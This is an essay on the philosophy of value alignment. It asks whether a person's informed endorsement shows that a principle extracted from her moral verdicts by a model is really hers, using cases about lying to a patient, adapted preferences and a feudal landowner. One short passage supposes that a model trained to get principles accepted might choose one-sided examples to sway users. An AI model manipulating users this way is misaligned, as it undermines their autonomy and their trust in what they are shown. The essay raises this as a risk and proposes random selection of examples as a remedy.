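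David Enoch asked why informed desires should count for more than actual ones if, as these theories hold, desires are what make things good. As Sobel describes it, the argument in Enoch's *Why idealize?* (2005) uses the example of a watch. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the reading made it three o'clock, any reading would be correct, and there would be no reason to improve the watch. Similarly, if Ana's acceptance makes S her value, it is unclear why she should be well informed first. If the information helps her detect something that is already there, her acceptance can be wrong, as a watch reading can.

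Sobel replies that information makes a desire more truly a desire for its object. A woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, without knowing that they are incompatible, wants the marriage as she imagines it. We can see the problem without first deciding what would be good for her. He compares this to a taste test in which people cleanse their palates between flavours of ice cream. The person running the test has a reason to ask for this even without a view about which flavour the tasters should prefer. Enoch defends his objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a reply to Sobel.

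If Sobel is right, his argument justifies telling Ana what S implies. If she accepts S without noticing that it permits the lie to the patient, she has accepted S only as she imagines it. But S permits the same lies whoever wrote it and whatever else fits her verdicts, so his argument doesn't justify telling her about C or where S came from. Those facts matter because "Your answers suggest that you think..." is a claim about Ana, and they show how little evidence there is for it. That reason makes sense only if some fact about Ana makes the claim true or false.

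It is therefore better to treat informed endorsement as evidence of a person's values than as what makes them hers. Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* discusses the similar view that people's preferences are reliable signs of what is good for them if they are good judges of it. Other evidence, such as Ana's later behaviour, can then count against her endorsement, which it could not do if her endorsement settled the matter by definition.

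### Rival principles that both pass

Suppose Ana knows everything the test requires and has a firm view about the patient. She will accept one of the principles, S or C, and reject the other, so the test works. But if she has no settled view, she might accept S when it comes with a story about a frightened patient, and C when it comes with a story about a patient who felt betrayed. She would be equally well informed and sincere both times, so both principles would count as her values, although they contradict each other about the patient.

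One reply is to make the test stricter, so that S counts only if Ana would accept it and reject C however the software presented them. Neither principle would then pass, and the software should report that she has no settled view on the point. That seems right, even though a designer who promised users a statement of their values may not like it.

Vague principles are a bigger problem because they have few definite implications to disclose. Gabriel describes a review by Jobin and colleagues of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that the documents converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but disagreed substantially about what they meant and how to apply them. People who agree that AI should be fair may disagree about whether fairness covers only procedures or also who gains and loses. Ana could accept "be honest, but kind" with complete information without committing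 herself to anything about the patient.

Before showing Ana a principle, a designer could require it to give a clear verdict on some diagnostic cases. This would exclude empty principles, but it would also exclude generics, which suit people whose views have exceptions they can't list.

### Accurate principles that people reject

Suppose Ana has judged 20 similar lies, ten told by her friends and ten by strangers. She excused eight of her friends' lies and two of the strangers'. The extracting model writes, "A lie is less wrong when someone you like tells it." Ana learns how the model derived this principle, sees the numbers, and indignantly rejects it.

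The principle accurately describes Ana's verdicts, but that doesn't show that the test has failed. If her values are the standards she wants to judge by, she is entitled to say that friendship shouldn't make a difference. According to *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu 1997), Connie Rosati raises a related objection to full-information theories. She objects that they identify a person with her current motives, although someone's ideals can conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies by counting the ideals among the motives. On either view, Ana's ideal of impartiality belongs to her, and a statistic about her verdicts isn't enough to override it.

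She could also have rejected the principle to protect herself. The software could test this by showing her the same lies again with the friends and strangers swapped. If she starts treating the two alike, she probably meant what she said. If she keeps excusing her friends and gives a new reason each time, the unflattering principle probably describes her better than her denial does. The software should then record both that the principle predicts her verdicts and that she rejects it.

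Dismissing rejections as denial without such a check would be worse, because both Ana's agreement and her disagreement would then be taken as evidence that the model had extracted the right principle.

### How the information reaches her

Learning something can change the person who learns it. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) considers people choosing between a religious and a secular life, or between the arts and business. Whichever life someone chooses, she will come to value some of what it contains. A fully informed adviser would have to appreciate both lives to compare them fairly. According to Norlin's (1995) review of the article, Rosati concludes that an adviser this adaptable would have no independent personality with which to prefer one life over the other.

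Sobel had already argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable. One of his examples is a first kiss. Someone could find out what many different kisses are like, but she can't experience each of them as her first.

Ana's views about lying could depend on her experience in the same way. After a year of working in a hospice, she might have seen enough people crushed by bad news to accept S. After a year of helping patients sue doctors who had lied to them, she might accept C. She would have learned true and relevant things in either job. Doing both wouldn't settle the question, because the first would affect how she saw the second.

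Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require a person to know everything about her options. A theory that required only what she is capable of knowing might avoid them. Informed endorsement requires even less knowledge, since it takes minutes to explain how the software produced S, what S implies and what the alternatives were. Ana also answers for herself, which avoids another of Rosati's objections, that people may not care what a better-informed version of themselves would want.

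Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" is a much more ambitious idea from AI research. It would have an AI system work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were". Klingefjord and colleagues object that it is unclear how a system would do this, and prefer to write down values that people can inspect. The further a test moves from Ana's actual answer, the harder it is for her to correct a mistake.

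Even a few facts have to be presented in some order, however. Ana could be told how S was produced, what it implies and what the alternatives are in six different orders, and either S or C could come first, which makes 12 orders even if the wording stays the same. She can see the facts in only one of them. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that Railton's theory needs to specify a particular way for a person to rationally acquire the desire that her informed self recommends. A designer likewise has to choose an order and report it.

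### Adapted preferences and selective disclosure

Suppose a woman named Mira grew up in a family where the women went without so that the men could have more. She judges cases accordingly, and the model extracts the principle "A woman should bear hardship without complaint." Mira learns exactly how the model produced it, considers the alternatives, and accepts it.

Gabriel quotes Amartya Sen's observation that someone who has had a life of misfortune "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than people who grew up in better circumstances. Telling Mira where the principle came from doesn't help, because the software only summarised what she already thought. The designer could also ask her to consider how she came to think it and what her life might have been like elsewhere. That might change her mind, but circumstances shape everyone's values, including those of people who think Mira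 should complain, so someone would have to decide which origins discredit a value.

Gabriel also considers an objective account of people's interests, such as health, education, autonomy and a sense of self-worth. This would protect Mira better than her own endorsement does, but it concerns what is good for her rather than what she values. We might conclude that she sincerely values endurance and that software acting for her shouldn't treat that value as a reason to give her less.

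Manipulation is a different problem because it can work through the disclosure itself. A designer who wanted people to accept S could tell Ana only the truth about both principles, but illustrate S with three lies that seem merciful and C with three cases in which insisting on the person's consent looks pedantic. A model trained to get principles accepted might do the same without anyone intending it. Klingefjord and colleagues admit a similar weakness in their trial. GPT-4 wrote the stories that participants judged, and the researchers say they need to do more work to learn how far a convincing story can sway people.

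The best remedy is to have software, rather than the extracting model, choose the examples at random from a large set of cases on which S and C disagree. People who don't know which principle Ana saw first could check the descriptions. Random selection would prevent one-sided examples, but Ana would still be reading someone's description of each case.

### Principles that are accepted, coherent and wrong

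A feudal landowner judges a hundred disputes between lords and serfs and sides with the lord every time. From his verdicts, a model extracts the principle "Serfs owe their lords obedience." The principle is abhorrent, even though it fits his verdicts perfectly and he accepts it knowing how the model derived it.

Brandt objects that reflective equilibrium lets people keep their prejudices. According to Brophy, defenders reply that independent evidence from fields such as psychology and sociology can undermine even strong intuitions. They accept that people may reach different, equally coherent equilibria, but think we can compare these on scope, simplicity and fit with the evidence, as scientists compare theories. They also think some of the remaining disagreement may be reasonable.

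These arguments are about whether the landowner is justified, but they don't show that the principle isn't his, and anyone who condemns him for his values assumes that it is. To describe people, a test must be able to attribute bad principles to them. Gabriel therefore warns that aligning AI with what people would want if they were rational and informed may not be enough. He cites David Hume's view that someone with full information and skill in choosing means can still have any aim, including harming others, and concludes that an AI system may need further limits on what it does.

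We could try to build those limits into the test by requiring the person to be rational in a stronger sense. Some philosophers, including Kant and Derek Parfit, hold that reason also applies to the choice of aims, so that it would be irrational to devote one's life to counting blades of grass. But Gabriel notes that even people who accept this view disagree about which aims reason requires. The landowner's principle would therefore pass or fail depending on the designer's moral theory, and we would no longer learn much about the landowner from the test.

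Whether a principle is justified can still affect whether someone endorses it. Most people who hold a moral principle think it is right, and some would give it up if they heard a good argument against it. If the landowner would abandon his principle after reading the case against serfdom, his endorsement depended on never having come across that case. Adding arguments to the information the test requires would bring it closer to wide equilibrium, but the test would then describe what he would think after an education he hasn't had.

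### Four ways to strengthen the test

A designer could require more than a single informed endorsement. Each of the following requirements would exclude some principles that aren't really the person's, but would also lead to mistakes.

| Requirement | A principle that could wrongly pass | A value that could wrongly fail |
|---|---|---|
| She still accepts the principle after learning about its rivals | S, if Ana keeps it only because she has already said yes | S, if she has always held it but loses confidence when she learns how the model chose it |
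| She approves of the process | Any misreading that a reasonable process happens to produce | A value she holds, if she distrusts the software that described it |
| She accepts it from several models and in several wordings | "Be honest, but kind" | A value that she recognises in only one phrasing |
| Her later conduct fits it | A principle that she began to follow because the software showed it to her | Honesty, for someone who lies when she is afraid |

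After Ana accepts S, the software tells her that C fits her answers equally well. If she then drops S, she had probably accepted it because she thought the software had found it in her answers. If she keeps it, she may just want to be consistent. A designer could estimate how often people keep S for that reason by telling a second group about C before asking whether they accept S. If fewer people accept S in the second group than kept it in the first, some of the first group were probably just being consistent. Mira would endorse her principle whether the disclosure came before or after she was asked.

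Before she sees any principles, Ana could endorse the process the software uses to collect verdicts and to write and check principles. This helps with legitimacy because it gives her a say in the method. But a voter can think an election was fair and still oppose the winner, so endorsing the process shouldn't count as endorsing S.

**Endorsement that is stable across models and wordings.** Several models could write principles from Ana's verdicts, and the software could keep only those she accepts in every version. This would filter out accidents, such as an odd sentence being randomly drawn to represent its group. However, it favours vague principles, whose meaning changes little when they are reworded. It also assumes that the models make different mistakes. If they have all learned from similar text to explain judgments about lies in terms of suffering, five of them might produce S and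 none C, and her stable acceptance of S would partly reflect their similar training text.

Gabriel takes from Rawls the idea that people should still endorse a principle after seeing how it works in practice. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that a value is harder to fake if people have to say what they pay attention to when they act on it, because they learn this only by acting on it regularly. A designer could therefore check Ana's endorsement against her later conduct by asking her, a few months later, about lies she has told or decided against. Her answers would show whether she had accepted a principle but never used it.

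Her conduct is a poor guide to whether she holds S or C, though, because the two principles imply the same verdict on most everyday lies. It also can't show that she held S before she read it, since reading S may have changed how she treats people.

A test with all four requirements would be very strict. Suppose each requirement passes 80% of a person's genuine values and 30% of the principles that aren't hers. If their errors were independent, all four together would pass 41% of her genuine values (0.8⁴) and less than 1% of the principles that aren't hers (0.3⁴). The errors are probably not independent, since a persuasive model could affect her answers, her loyalty to them and her conduct, so more principles that aren't hers would pass than this calculation suggests.

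Whether a strict test is worth losing more than half of someone's genuine values depends on what the principles are for. If Ana uses the loop to think about lying, it may be enough to show her S and C with the cases where they lead to different judgments. She can drop S whenever she likes, and a mistake would do her little harm. An assistant that answered patients' questions on her behalf would need a much stricter test, and Ana's endorsement alone would not be enough. Klingefjord and colleagues define legitimacy as depending on the people affected by a system, and S would affect the patient who asked for the truth.
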